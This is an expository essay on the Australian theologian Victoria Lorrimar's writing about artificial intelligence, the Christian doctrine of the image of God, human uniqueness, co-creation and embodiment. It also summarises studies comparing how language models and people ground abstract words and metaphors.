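# Victoria Lorrimar on artificial intelligence, the image of God and human distinctiveness

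## Victoria Lorrimar's work and the idea of the image of God

Victoria Lorrimar is an Australian theologian who directs the Centre for Technology and Human Futures at the University of Notre Dame Australia. Much of her writing is about how Christians should view technologies that promise to change human beings or, like artificial intelligence (AI), to imitate them. AI bears on the Christian teaching of the imago Dei (Latin for "image of God"), which holds that God made human beings in God's own image. Many Christians have understood this to mean that humans have something no other creature has, and for centuries the most common answer was the power to reason. A machine that reasons, or seems to, makes it harder to hold that reason sets humans apart.

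### From the laboratory to theology

Lorrimar comes from Perth and first took a degree in genetics and biochemistry at the University of Western Australia. On Trinity College Queensland's page *Dr Victoria Lorrimar*, she recalls that a little time in the laboratory persuaded her that theology was the better place to explore her bigger questions. While studying for a Master of Divinity, she still worked on science and innovation for the Western Australian government, and later in private research on neurodegenerative disorders.

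Lorrimar then completed a doctorate at Oxford in 2018, according to the University of Queensland's *Dr Victoria Lorrimar*. The theologian Alister McGrath supervised it. According to ISCAST's profile *Victoria Lorrimar*, her thesis asked how theologians who regard humans as co-creators with God could respond to proposals to enhance people technologically. So she came to AI through the question of human enhancement, and she keeps returning to that question in her later writing on AI.

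According to the University of Notre Dame Australia's staff page *Dr Victoria Lorrimar*, she lectured at Trinity College Queensland from 2018 to 2022 in systematic theology, the attempt to set out Christian doctrine as a connected whole, and moved to Notre Dame in 2023. In March 2026 the university launched the Centre for Technology and Human Futures with Lorrimar as director (*Notre Dame officially launches Centre for Technology and Human Futures*, 2026). The centre's partner is the Institute for Ethics and the Common Good at the University of Notre Dame in the United States, whose director, the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, gave the launch lecture. Lorrimar said that how to think about AI is "one of the most pressing questions of our time".

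Lorrimar is also a fellow of ISCAST, an Australian organisation that promotes conversation between Christian faith and the sciences. The 2025 special issue of its journal, *Christian Perspectives on Science and Technology*, titled *Artificial and Spiritual Intelligence*, lists her on the advisory board. Several contributors have written about AI and the image of God, but her advisory role does not make her responsible for what they write.

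### What the image of God means

The teaching starts from a few lines in the Bible's first chapter. In the King James translation of Genesis 1:26, God says, "Let us make man in our image, after our likeness". In the next verse God does so, creating both male and female. Genesis does not explain what the likeness consists in, and only a handful of later passages mention it.

Sara Lumbreras (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?*, notes that believers have used the image of God to justify the dignity of every human being and to support human rights. The idea has also been the standard religious basis for human distinctiveness, meaning whatever sets humans apart from other creatures and from machines.

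In *Science Fiction and Christian Theology*, Lorrimar (2025) sorts interpretations of the image of God in the usual way, into substantive, functional and relational readings, and defines them in a single sentence. Michael Burdett, a theologian who has written with her more than once, gives a much longer account in his own article, *The Image of God and Human Uniqueness* (Burdett 2015). He goes through the readings one by one and asks where each locates human uniqueness.

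On the **substantive reading**, the image of God is a capacity humans have, usually reason, although theologians have also proposed language, the will, self-awareness and even the emotions. The early Church Fathers developed this view in conversation with Greek philosophy, where Aristotle had called the human being the rational animal, and medieval scholars kept it prominent. Burdett names Olli-Pekka Vainio among its present-day defenders. If the capacity is reason, a woman checking a proof would display the image by using it, and she would still bear the image while asleep. It is much harder to explain how a person who has lost the capacity, or never had it, would bear the image.

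The **functional reading** places the image in a task God gives humans, such as caring for creation on God's behalf. The Old Testament scholar Gerhard von Rad is a representative figure. He and others compared Genesis with Egyptian and Mesopotamian texts in which a king represented a god before his subjects, and they argued that Genesis extends this royal office to everyone. On this reading, a farmer who rests a field so that the soil can recover bears the image by acting as God's deputy. Burdett adds that many who hold this view regard rule over the earth as a consequence of the image rather than the image itself.

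The **relational reading**, represented by the Swiss Protestant theologian Karl Barth, locates the image in relationship with God and with other people. It draws on the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between meeting someone as a "thou" and handling something as an "it". On this reading, God addresses human beings as "thou", and that address makes them image-bearers. A newborn who can neither reason nor look after anything would therefore bear the image, since God's address does not depend on the child's ability to answer. Some versions put more weight on the human ability to form deep relationships with others. A newborn qualifies less clearly under those versions, because bearing the image again depends partly on an ability.

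Burdett also describes a fourth, dynamic reading, which Lorrimar's list omits. In this reading, people grow into the image over time, with Christ as its full measure, and humans are unique because they can be transformed towards him. Theologians can also combine these readings. Burdett quotes Gijsbert van den Brink, who holds that God called humans to be stewards, gave them the capacity for responsible relationships, and equipped them with the traits that stewardship and these relationships require.

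### Why many theologians moved away from reason

Lorrimar reports that the substantive reading, with reason as the crucial capacity, dominated for most of Christian history and has more recently given way to functional and relational readings. Marius Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the change to evolutionary and cognitive research, which made it harder to say that humans are distinctive and led theologians to adjust the doctrine.

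If the image of God is a capacity that also separates humans from animals, the doctrine depends on the factual claim that no other creature has that capacity. Evolution makes such a clean break unlikely, since human abilities developed from those of earlier animals. Victorians grasped this quickly. Burdett describes an 1882 cartoon in the magazine *Punch*, "Man is But a Worm", which showed a progression from a worm through a series of creatures to an English gentleman tipping his hat to Darwin. Today people often make the same point by saying that humans and chimpanzees are 98 per cent alike genetically, and fields such as primatology and comparative psychology study the boundary between human and animal minds. If a chimpanzee turns out to reason a little, the theologian has to say that it bears the image a little, that only reasoning above some threshold counts, or that the image is not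 reason after all.

Defenders of the substantive reading reply that a difference of degree can be large enough to amount to a difference in kind, and language is their best example. Burdett cites Michael Tomasello, Steven Pinker and Noam Chomsky, who all hold in some form that human language is unique. People can produce an unlimited number of sentences from a limited stock of words and clauses. But this reply leaves a doctrine about human dignity uncomfortably dependent on the results of future experiments.

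Defining the image of God as a task or a relationship does not carry that risk, at least not directly. God could give the care of the earth to a species that shares most of its abilities with its closest relatives, and could address that species as "thou" whatever primatologists discover. But caring for creation takes foresight, and answering God takes some kind of understanding, so these definitions still presuppose certain capacities. Van den Brink accepts this in his combined view.

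Science was probably not the only cause, either. By Burdett's own account, the functional reading grew out of biblical scholarship on ancient kingship, and the relational reading out of Buber's philosophy and Protestant theology, so neither depended on Darwin. Lorrimar adds the moral concern that people have used particular versions of the doctrine to justify social hierarchies and to exclude those they judged to lack the defining characteristics. This concern applies most to the substantive reading, because a person can be said to lack a capacity.

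Lorrimar herself points out that interpreters have always disagreed about the doctrine and that few biblical passages support it, and she warns against relying on it too heavily for a theological anthropology, or account of what a human being is. She does not choose among the three readings in that discussion, so anyone who wants to cite her in support of a "relational" or "functional" answer to AI has to draw on another part of her work.

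### Where she has written and spoken about AI

Her statements on AI span nearly a decade, and many are short or made in passing. The earliest item on her university's list is an article she wrote with Burdett for The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the public. "How Bladerunner 2049 Prepares Us to Welcome Robots for Real" appeared on 6 October 2017 and was prompted by that year's film about manufactured beings who look and act like humans. On 20 July 2018 she was a panellist on ABC Radio National's *God Forbid*, in the episode "Artificial Intelligence: Activating Humanity's God Mode". A 2019 article covered a closely related subject, mind-uploading, which is the imagined copying of a human mind onto a computer.

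In 2021 she contributed a chapter, "The Future of Humanity", to *The Robot Will See You Now*, a collection on AI and Christian faith that John Wyatt and Stephen N. Williams edited. The book covers medicine, employment and security, and includes theological responses from an orthodox Christian standpoint.

Lorrimar's best-known book, *Human Technological Enhancement and Theological Anthropology* (2022), is about human enhancement, the use of technology to extend what people can do or how long they live. It is good evidence for her views on technology and human creativity, but only supporting evidence for her views on AI. Its index lists artificial intelligence on just six pages (33, 193, 275–277 and 279), four of which fall within the page range for mind-uploading. The imago Dei has no main entry and appears only under "created co-creator", with two page numbers. "Created co-creator" is Philip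 Hefner's name for humans as creatures, made by God, who take part in God's continuing creation.

Not all of Lorrimar's talks for ISCAST were about AI. In the 2022 series that ISCAST ran with its New Zealand partner, her topic was whether drugs or brain technology could enhance faith and morality, and the computer scientist Neil Dodgson had the session on AI (New Zealand Christians in Science, *Beyond Brave New World*, 2022). Dodgson also explained AI at ISCAST's conference in July 2023, where Lorrimar was scheduled for a twenty-minute slot titled "Co-Creators?" (ISCAST, *The Scientific & Spiritual Human Program*, 2023). She then joined the geneticist Philip Batterham and the theologian Brian Edgar for a panel. According to the recording page, ISCAST's *Transhumanism, AI, Future Technologies, and Christianity*, they discussed AI alongside transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome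 basic human limits such as ageing and death.

That recording is her only appearance on ISCAST's AI resource page, and no ISCAST essay on AI under her own name has been found. Dorobantu wrote the piece most easily mistaken for hers, which is on the imago Dei and AI and appears in ISCAST's journal.

Lorrimar published a short scholarly article on AI in the journal *American Religion* in 2023. The references in her book *Science Fiction and Christian Theology* (2025) give its title as "Going beyond the anxiety-awe spectrum by putting the human back into artificial intelligence". As the title indicates, she wants to move beyond both anxiety and awe.

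The 2025 book contains her fullest discussion of the subject. She discusses AI in the sections on the body and on human uniqueness, where she reads novels by Kazuo Ishiguro, Becky Chambers and others alongside the work of theologians. Lorrimar sets aside whether the technologies are feasible, calling it "the least interesting thing about them", so she does not forecast what machines will be able to do. She also says she aims to open up questions rather than build a system of conclusions. She describes other theologians' views at length, sometimes without giving her own judgement, so a striking sentence in the book may well express someone else's position.

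Since then her work on AI has become more practical. The University of Notre Dame Australia's page *Centre for Technology and Human Futures* names her as principal investigator of "Asking the Algorithm", a study of people who turn to generative AI for spiritual guidance and meaning. In *The technological paradigm, AI and the human person* (2026), the Catholic weekly The Tablet advertised a webinar on *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of that year, at which she was due to speak on 20 October. The Tablet's report a week later, *AI technology has 'enormous' benefits* (2026), includes her remarks on algorithms and medical diagnosis.

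## Does AI threaten human uniqueness?

The worry that AI will cost humans their uniqueness rests on a short argument:

1. Humans bear God's image because of some feature that only they have.
2. AI can come to have that feature.
3. So the image of God no longer sets humans apart.

Lorrimar does not lay out the argument this way, but its first premise has deep roots in the doctrine. Burdett reads Genesis as making the image the decisive difference between human beings and the rest of creation. Even if the argument works, humans would still have the feature and bear the image, though they would no longer be the only ones. That conclusion becomes frightening if human worth depends on being the only ones, and Lorrimar's most useful remarks on AI concern that assumption.

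### A machine that proves theorems

The argument is strongest against the substantive reading, on which the image of God is a capacity such as reason. Proving theorems is about as pure as reasoning gets, and machines now do it at the highest level. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten major open problems in mathematics. OpenAI estimates that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the rates for its Sol model. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes some AI contributions to mathematics as both significant and autonomous.

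A defender of the substantive reading can reply that the capacity it refers to is not the ability to find proofs. Jiménez-Rodríguez's definition of human intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Instrument, Imago Dei or Figura Hominis?* (2026) supports this reply. Drawing on the Second Vatican Council and Thomas Aquinas, he describes an intelligence that seeks truth beyond mere data and reaches its goal in knowing and loving God. A program can output a correct proof without loving anything, and such a program lacks human intelligence on this definition.

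This reply loses the public evidence that made reason attractive as a mark of human uniqueness, because nobody can test for love of truth the way they can check a proof. The definition also still relies on a capacity, and a person with advanced dementia may show no more sign of it than the machine does.

Redefining intelligence each time a machine succeeds carries a further risk. Dorobantu, a longtime player of the board game Go, recalls that its masters often explain a move by saying it looked beautiful, and that experts expected computers to need decades more to match them. But in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the greatest players. He observes that people stop calling an ability intelligent once they understand how a machine does it, and he worries that humans could lose esteem in the same way if science ever explained them completely.

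### A machine that manages land

Suppose the owners of a cattle station let an AI system manage its pastures. The system reads soil sensors and moves the herd before the grass runs out, and after ten years the land and the animals are healthier than under any human manager. On the functional reading, which takes the image of God to be the task of caring for creation, the system seems to be doing the image-bearer's job.

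Dorobantu raises the possibility that a superintelligent AI in charge of the whole world might be a better steward than humanity, which he thinks has set a low standard, given industrial farming and a warming climate. He answers with the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae's view that humans have a priestly task, which is to raise the world towards God so that creatures can meet their Creator in it. Practical stewardship, such as managing pasture well, is only the worldly side of that vocation. Dorobantu also distinguishes the vocation from the futurist Ray Kurzweil's hope that machines will fill the universe with intelligence. He argues that information is not spirit, and that spreading it through the cosmos would have no point apart from God's love for creation.

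This will persuade only those who already accept the priestly task, and it makes the function depend on a relationship with God, as Dorobantu acknowledges. The royal imagery behind the functional reading offers a simpler defence. A deputy holds office because the king appointed him. A neighbour does not become the executor of an estate just because he would manage it better, and the station's owners are still responsible for what their system does to the herd. So competence alone would not give the machine the office. But this defence does not explain why God appointed humans. If he chose them simply because they were the most capable candidates, the machine's performance becomes relevant again.

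### A chatbot treated as a friend

Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot every evening. It remembers his wife's name, asks about his bad knee and never tires of him, and he calls it his friend. If the image of God lies in forming deep relationships, as the relational reading holds, the chatbot seems to be a candidate for bearing that image. The relational reading may therefore not free the doctrine from comparisons of ability, as it had seemed to.

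Dorobantu, who submitted his article before ChatGPT's release, anticipated this. He concedes that no convincing scientific theory explains why some things have inner experience and others do not, so he thinks it unwise to declare that machines will never be selves. He replies that people seek relationships because they are mortal and incomplete, and that they become close by risking hurt. An AI with backup copies on several computers risks very little. Christians see the same vulnerability in God, who in Christ accepted suffering and death out of love. For Dorobantu, then, humans image God in their love and weakness rather than in their power. In the widower's case, only he takes a risk, because he would grieve if the company closed the service and the chatbot would not.

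This is a convincing account of human friendship but a weaker argument for excluding machines, because engineers could build a robot with no backup. Dorobantu also supposes that an AI would decide everything by cold calculation and so would never risk loving anyone. That description fits a chess program better than a chatbot trained on human conversation. He is predicting what AI will probably be like, and he mostly presents it as a prediction.

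Karl Barth's version of the relational reading is easier to defend, because it holds that being addressed by God makes someone an image-bearer. A machine could not earn that address through conversational skill, and no engineer could supply it. But Barth's version does not explain why God could never address a machine.

### Lorrimar's answer: creatures who create

Lorrimar approaches human uniqueness by considering humans as makers. Her 2017 chapter "Human Uniqueness and Technology: Are We Co-Creators with God?" appeared in a volume from a European conference on whether humans are special. According to the volume's editors, Fuller, Evers and colleagues (2017), in *Issues in Science and Theology*, she questions the habit of equating what is specific to humans with the human genome, and looks instead to their use of technology. She builds on Philip Hefner's idea of the created co-creator and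 Ronald Cole-Turner's interpretation of it, adding imagination and the stories through which people form their identity and hopes.

On its own, the claim about technology would be easy to challenge. Using technology is one more human feature, and AI agents that write software and operate other programs have it too. Whether Lorrimar can avoid this objection depends on what Hefner meant.

Hefner, a Lutheran theologian in Chicago, coined "created co-creator" in the early 1980s and developed the idea most fully in *The Human Factor* (1993). *The Scientific Character of Philip Hefner's "Created Co-Creator"* (Lorrimar 2017) examines each part of the idea, starting with "created". Being created means here that people do not choose their genes or their place in an ecosystem, and that they have no rank above the other creatures in it. Evolution, which Hefner regards as God's way of working, produced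 an animal that combines genetic and cultural information.

Hefner calls that animal free, mainly in the sense that it has to act and has to tell stories that justify its actions. A family deciding whether to prolong a parent's life with medical treatment, for example, cannot avoid choosing, and it may draw on the commandment to honour one's parents to make sense of the choice. Hefner uses the term "co-creator" for this freedom to decide and to shape what comes next, always in dependence on God. Its purpose is to bring about "the future that is most wholesome" for the nature that gave birth to humanity. He ties this to the imago Dei, which he takes to mean that humans can be "the vehicle for grace toward the creation".

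Hefner wanted his theology to be open to testing. He borrowed a scheme from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, in which researchers protect a central claim with smaller hypotheses that evidence can refute. Lorrimar judges that evidence could refute only three of Hefner's nine hypotheses. One of these, that genes and culture evolve together, has good support. For example, after people began to domesticate animals, mutations that let adults digest milk spread in some populations. Several of the other hypotheses go beyond what science can establish. Biologists infer what a protein does from its structure, but they would generally be reluctant to infer what human life is for. Wholesomeness is a reasonable standard, but Lorrimar asks how anyone should apply it when the interests of different parts of nature conflict.

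Lorrimar keeps Hefner's model anyway. She thinks it largely fits current science and is richer than a scientific account because its claims about purpose and grace come from faith. She objects that Hefner gives the impression that theology could do without such commitments, and she thinks he only hints at the role of imagination.

In the abstract of her doctoral thesis, *Enhancing humanity* (2019), Lorrimar blames this "deficit of imagination" on an overly rational theory of knowledge that he inherited from earlier writers on science and religion. To correct it, she draws on J. R. R. Tolkien, who called human storytelling "sub-creation" and believed that stories could convey ultimate truths. Tolkien distrusted technology, so his idea is not enough on its own to address enhancement, and she tries to combine the strengths of both men. Her 2022 book develops this plan. Theologians had discussed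 human creativity almost entirely in terms of art, and she extends the discussion to technology.

Lorrimar's interest in imagination is partly practical, because transhumanists often use science fiction to develop and spread their hopes, and because she holds that imagination is central to moral reasoning. For example, someone deciding whether to build a robot companion for a nursing home needs more than a general principle about wholesome futures. They have to imagine what an afternoon there is like for a resident.

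Lorrimar explains most clearly how human creativity relates to God's in *Technology can now 'enhance' humanity*, an essay she wrote for The Melbourne Anglican, which ISCAST republished. She compares two Hebrew verbs. *Bara*, the verb in the Bible's opening line, occurs about 50 times in the Old Testament, always with God as its subject. *Yatsar* describes God forming the first human from the earth, but biblical writers also use it for human craftsmen such as potters. She concludes that some creating belongs to God alone, but that God invites humans to collaborate in the wider project through technology as well as art.

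One of her two examples of human *yatsar*, Habakkuk 2:18, is an odd choice because it mocks a craftsman who trusts in an idol he made himself. The verse supports her point about vocabulary. She does not draw out its warning, though the essay does criticise people who present technology as a saviour.

The belief that God made humans to create raises the question of what they should not create. Hefner recalls in an interview with the theologian Ted Peters (*Creating an AI Co-Creator?*, Patheos, 2023) that Holmes Rolston publicly denounced the idea of the created co-creator as a threat to the environment. Lorrimar shares some of this unease and suggests that talking about reducing humanity's ecological footprint may be more helpful than drawing attention to human agency. Enhancement makes the problem more acute, because if humans are entitled to improve nature, they may also claim the right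 to redesign themselves.

In the ISCAST essay, Lorrimar argues that Christians should stop rejecting technologies wholesale as "playing God" and instead weigh the motives behind each one and its outcomes, giving priority to justice, equality and mercy. The restraint therefore comes from ethics rather than from the idea of co-creation, which by itself sets few limits. Near the end of the 2022 book, she admits that her framework gives no quick or easy answers about particular enhancements.

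### Would a creative machine share in the image?

On Lorrimar's account, making AI is very likely an exercise of the creativity God intended for humans. *Enhancing humanity* lists AI with genetic engineering and nanotechnology among the technologies that prompt her turn to co-creation, and her ISCAST essay describes technological activity as part of the purpose for which God created humans. She does not describe building AI as an exercise of the image of God in either text. That conclusion requires Hefner's link between co-creation and the image of God, which Lorrimar reports without clearly adopting.

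According to Amo Usanos and Farrugia (2026), in *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* treats technological innovation as, in a certain way, a human share in God's act of creation. It also describes people, made in the Creator's image, as continuing his work through their own.

In her article on Hefner, the ISCAST essay and the remarks reported from her 2026 oration, Lorrimar does not say whether an AI that creates would itself share in the image of God. Other theologians have answered the question, and Jiménez-Rodríguez sorts their answers into three positions.

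| Position | Representative | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is an instrument and cannot be the image of God | Marius Dorobantu | Only humans can have personal relationships with God and each other |
| AI is an image of the human being (*imago hominis*) | Noreen Herzfeld | People model AI on their own intelligence, actions and relationships |
| AI could become the image of God | Braden Molhoek | A sufficiently general AI could do creative work |

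The label "instrument" overstates Dorobantu's certainty, since he declines to rule out machine selves. Herzfeld later proposed widening the imago Dei to include AI as a member of humanity's "cognitive family". Jiménez-Rodríguez himself calls AI a *figura hominis*, a figure of the human, which he considers more than an instrument.

Molhoek matters most for Lorrimar because he starts from the model she defends. If co-creating means producing new and valuable things, his conclusion follows easily, and the original argument can be made again with creativity in place of reason. Hefner was more hesitant. He wrote that humans may end up creating a co-creator of their own, but he told Patheos that robots can function as humans without being human. He gave the example of a dog that fetches a beer from the fridge, which performs a human function but is still a dog.

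Lorrimar's ISCAST essay offers material for a better reply, although she does not apply it to AI. She describes human life as both a gift from God and a task that requires a response. A machine could compose a symphony without receiving its existence as a gift or responding to anyone. If co-creation includes that response, creative output alone does not show that a machine is a co-creator. Molhoek could still ask what would happen if a machine did respond.

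### Worth without achievement

Lorrimar's most direct statement on human worth and AI comes from the Mary Aikenhead Oration, which she gave in Sydney in 2026. Catholic Religious Australia's *AI poses questions on what it means to be human* reproduces Michael Cook's report of it from The Catholic Weekly. According to Cook, Lorrimar was summarising *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence, when she said, "A person's worth doesn't depend on possessing specific skills". In her summary, worth comes from the inherent dignity of a person whom God created in his image, not from cognitive and technological achievements or individual success. She used the Vatican's reasoning in her own case against treating people as projects to optimise.

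That statement is about worth, while the argument's first premise is about the image. But if worth comes from the image, and humans bear the image because of a skill, then worth depends on a skill. Anyone who accepts the statement therefore has to deny that humans bear the image because of a skill or achievement, so the first premise fails if the feature it relies on is a skill or achievement. A machine could outdo every living mathematician without lowering the worth of any of them, or of someone who never learned to count.

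According to Catholic Religious Australia, Lorrimar also reported the Church's view that human intelligence involves far more than computation. That view is a reason to deny the second premise, that AI can come to have the feature. But this reason rests on disputed claims about minds and machines, and the point about worth holds without it.

If worth does not depend on any capacity, it is hard to explain why humans have it and dogs or computers do not. One answer is that God chose humans. This explains their worth without appealing to capacities, but it does not explain why God could not choose others as well. Another answer is that humans are, as Lorrimar's summary describes them, embodied, relational, moral and spiritual creatures. But if those traits explain why only humans have this worth, then it depends on capacities after all, which again raises the question of whether people who lack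 them have it.

Lorrimar's reported remarks do not settle whether only humans bear God's image, and her main purpose may not require an answer. A woman with dementia keeps her full worth whether or not anything else in the universe bears that image. To show that only humans do, Lorrimar would need a further claim about either God's choice or human nature.

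## Why the body matters to being human

A computer program can prove theorems without having a human body, so the body is an obvious place to look for a difference between humans and AI. Lorrimar makes her main case for the body's importance in *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition* (2019). Her argument concerns how people think, and she does not use it to show that only humans bear God's image.

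### What mind uploading would copy

In an interview quoted in Eternity News' *How close are we to 'living forever' in digital form?*, Lorrimar explains how mind uploading would work: "the human brain can be scanned and read and copied". A computer would then run the copied information, and the person's mental life would continue without the body. The article cites neuroscientist Michael Graziano's 2019 prediction that this would take centuries. One team had needed almost ten years to map the brain of a roundworm, which has only about 300 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

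The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the proposal to transfer a human mind to a machine in 1988. He held that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and called the rest "mere jelly". Ray Kurzweil expects a gradual transfer that people would hardly notice. Lorrimar challenges their shared assumption that the mind is something like a program, which could move to new hardware and remain the same program.

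### From physical warmth to a warm welcome

Lorrimar first draws on research on metaphor. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that metaphors shape thought as well as speech, and that many of them grow out of bodily experience. In one of Lorrimar's examples, a child in a parent's arms feels warm and loved at the same time, and later understands "a warm welcome" or "the cold shoulder" without thinking about temperature. Similarly, people watch the water rise as they fill a glass, and they go on to speak of climbing a career ladder or of a plummeting stock market. But she notes that "the mind is a computer" does not depend directly on bodily experience, and that future metaphors may have no physical side at all.

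She then turns to phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience as people live it. Maurice Merleau-Ponty held that people know the world through their bodies before they reflect on it. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described habits learned so deeply that they become second nature. A guest at a front door, for example, usually knows whether to offer a hand or a hug without thinking about it. Lorrimar takes from these writers the idea that human beings are hybrids, and that a sharp division between mind and body misdescribes them.

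Embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body and living in the world through it, turns this idea into a research programme. Lorrimar borrows the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro's division of the field into three hypotheses:

- **Conceptualization:** people's concepts depend on their senses and movements.
- **Replacement:** direct interaction between body and surroundings does much of the work that older theories assigned to mental representations.
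- **Constitution:** things outside the brain can be part of the mind's physical basis.

Lorrimar does not choose among them. She cites brain scans showing that thinking involves many regions at once, and "mirror neurons", which appear to respond both when people move and when they see others move. This evidence ties thought to movement and perception, but a detailed enough copy of the brain might preserve those ties. She warns against discarding older theories too early, and claims only that the body grounds thinking more strongly than most people have recognised.

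She concludes from this that a computer might have some kind of mind but could not have a human one, because "human minds come in human bodies".

A woman's upload would remember her body, so the phrase "warm welcome" would still make sense to it. Lorrimar compares this to how people who become deaf later in life tend to keep their earlier speech patterns. But language keeps changing, and new metaphors come from new bodily habits, as "swipe left" came from moving a finger across a phone. An upload without a body would miss such experiences and might develop metaphors that embodied people could not follow. A language model, which learns to produce text from vast amounts of human writing, has no bodily memories of warmth, only what people have written about it. Lorrimar calls this kind of knowledge embodied, "albeit secondhand".

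### Three claims about the body

It is easy to slide from Lorrimar's conclusion to larger ones. Three claims need separating:

| Claim | Does Lorrimar defend it in the 2019 article? |
|---|---|
| Human thought depends on a body | Yes |
| A mind of any kind needs a body | No. She allows that disembodied AI may develop its own metaphors |
| The image of God includes the body | No. She leaves open whether AI could image God |

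On the third claim, Lorrimar cites the theologian Karen O'Donnell, who argues that AI may be able to learn to image God. Lorrimar calls this argument a good example of how theology should engage with new technology, but her praise does not amount to agreement. She also says that a theological account of humanity need not exclude uploads or AI. This is in tension with her claim that a computer could not have a human mind. She may think that a being could belong to humanity without having a human mind, but she does not explain how.

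The first claim could mean that bodies shaped the way people now think, which the evidence from metaphor supports well. It could also mean, more strongly, that a mind stops being human when it loses its body. Lorrimar's comparison with deafness suggests that the mind would change gradually. On its first day, an upload might think much as the woman did, but after a century it might think much less like her. Lorrimar goes further when she states flatly that a computer could not have a human mind.

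### Creatures, incarnation and resurrection

Lorrimar's theological interest is mainly in how changes to the body would affect faith. She draws on the philosopher James K. A. Smith, who argues that repeated acts of worship shape what people love by drawing them bodily into a story. A congregation that kneels together learns something that a written summary of its beliefs would not teach. Lorrimar expects mind uploading to change doctrine as well as worship, because theologians also think in bodily metaphors. She calls this a challenge for theologians, or "more positively, an opportunity". She does not think Christian teaching about human beings forbids uploading.

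Lorrimar points out that the imperishable resurrection body Paul describes in 1 Corinthians 15 is, like uploading, a radical departure from present life. Christians therefore cannot reject uploading merely because it would transform human embodiment. *Mormon Bodies and Mind Uploading* (2015) goes much further, arguing that in the Mormon account of bodily life, death and resurrection, a mind moves from one embodiment to another, which would be impossible unless minds could change their material.

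A Christian can reply that Paul describes a mortal body putting on immortality. God would be transforming a person, who need not be a pattern that a machine could copy. Lorrimar does not make this reply in the 2019 article, but it fits her remark in the Undeceptions podcast episode *Homo Deus* that God is "the ultimate agent of redemption" and that people cannot engineer their own redemption.

In *Creatures Bound For Glory*, Burdett and Lorrimar develop that thought by describing humans as creatures who depend on God and can flourish now, and whom God will also raise to share in the divine life. They use the theologian Jürgen Moltmann's terms to distinguish a future that continues the present (*futurum*) from one that arrives as the fulfilment of God's promise (*adventus*). Only grace brings the second, though technology may improve the first. They therefore consider enhancements "neither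 categorically prohibited nor imperative".

In the same article, Burdett and Lorrimar write that "without the body there is no relation", but they are summarising the theologian Celia Deane-Drummond, who objects that uploading denies the body's importance to human flourishing. They place her among theologians who stress creaturehood, and they think theologians on each side of the debate tend to neglect what the other side stresses. The quotation is therefore poor evidence for Lorrimar's own position.

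Lorrimar's case for the body does not rest on the incarnation, the belief that God became human in Christ. *Creatures Bound For Glory* cites Kathryn Tanner's view that the incarnation gives humans a natural connection with God. A speaker in Christianity Today's *Your Brain Is Not a Computer* uses the doctrine more directly, saying that Christianity contributes a "sanctification of our mortal flesh." This could support the claim that the image of God includes the body, since God would hardly take on something irrelevant to being human. The claim would still need further argument, because a body could matter to God without being part of the image.

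### Could a simulated body be enough?

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define a mental state by the role it plays. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature pull away. On this view, any material organised in the right way could support a mind, silicon as well as neurons.

A functionalist can accept everything Lorrimar takes from metaphor research and still propose giving an uploaded mind a simulated body. Lorrimar reports that Kurzweil expects an uploaded mind to need a body, because so much human thinking concerns physical needs and desires. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes virtual bodies that would provide the same sensations as biological ones. An uploaded mind in such a body could hug a friend, feel warm and keep forming new metaphors.

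Lorrimar answers only in part. She observes that uploaded minds in fiction usually have virtual bodies, and suggests that people may be unable to imagine existing without a body at all. This counts against Moravec, who expected uploads to need simulated bodies only for a while. It does little against Bostrom, who already gives the uploaded mind a body. Bostrom's case also gets support from the philosopher Andy Clark, whom Lorrimar herself quotes on the importance of the body. Clark thinks that the boundary between a person and their tools can move, and if so, it is hard to see why a simulated arm could never become part of someone.

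A better reply is that, to think like a human, a simulation would have to include the body's vulnerability as well as its sensations. Warmth matters to a baby because the baby will die without it. An upload could feel the same warmth with nothing at stake. Its designers could restore the stakes by adding hunger, ageing and death, but then the upload would lose the immortality that made uploading attractive. Functionalism survives this argument, since a complete simulation might still think like a human, but the promised escape from the body conflicts with keeping a human way of thinking.

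### Language models and secondhand warmth

Language models are a different test, because they use metaphors fluently without having had a human body. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) compared 21 models with people on abstract words, whose meaning Lakoff and Johnson trace to bodily experience. In the main experiment, each model listed four things in response to each of 293 nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into sensation and movement, emotion and inner states, social life, and mere word association. They measured how closely the pattern of answers across the words matched the human pattern, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

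The best model scored about 0.37, while the estimated agreement between two groups of people was about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Models relied more on word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less. Larger models did not reliably do better.

The results changed when the researchers asked the models directly how strongly each of 751 nouns related to 14 dimensions, such as touch, colour and emotion. The best model then scored 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did score higher. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover the human associations when asked for them, but do not use them as people do when answering freely.

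That is roughly what Lorrimar's idea of secondhand knowledge would predict. But the experiments had no comparison model with a body, so the gap could come from how developers train chatbots. They also tested abstract words rather than metaphors. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether models score well on metaphor partly because of how researchers build the tests, often by replacing a metaphor with its literal meaning. It concludes that the scores depend more on surface features than on deep understanding. Even a model that judged every metaphor correctly might not process metaphors as people do. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave human-like answers but had internal representations organised differently from people's.

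People also learn a great deal secondhand. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that humans acquire concepts from actions such as grasping and also from language alone. Someone who has never held a rope can learn from a book what a bowline is. People and language models therefore differ partly in how much of their learning comes from language alone, though people can build on some direct experience, which a text-only model lacks.

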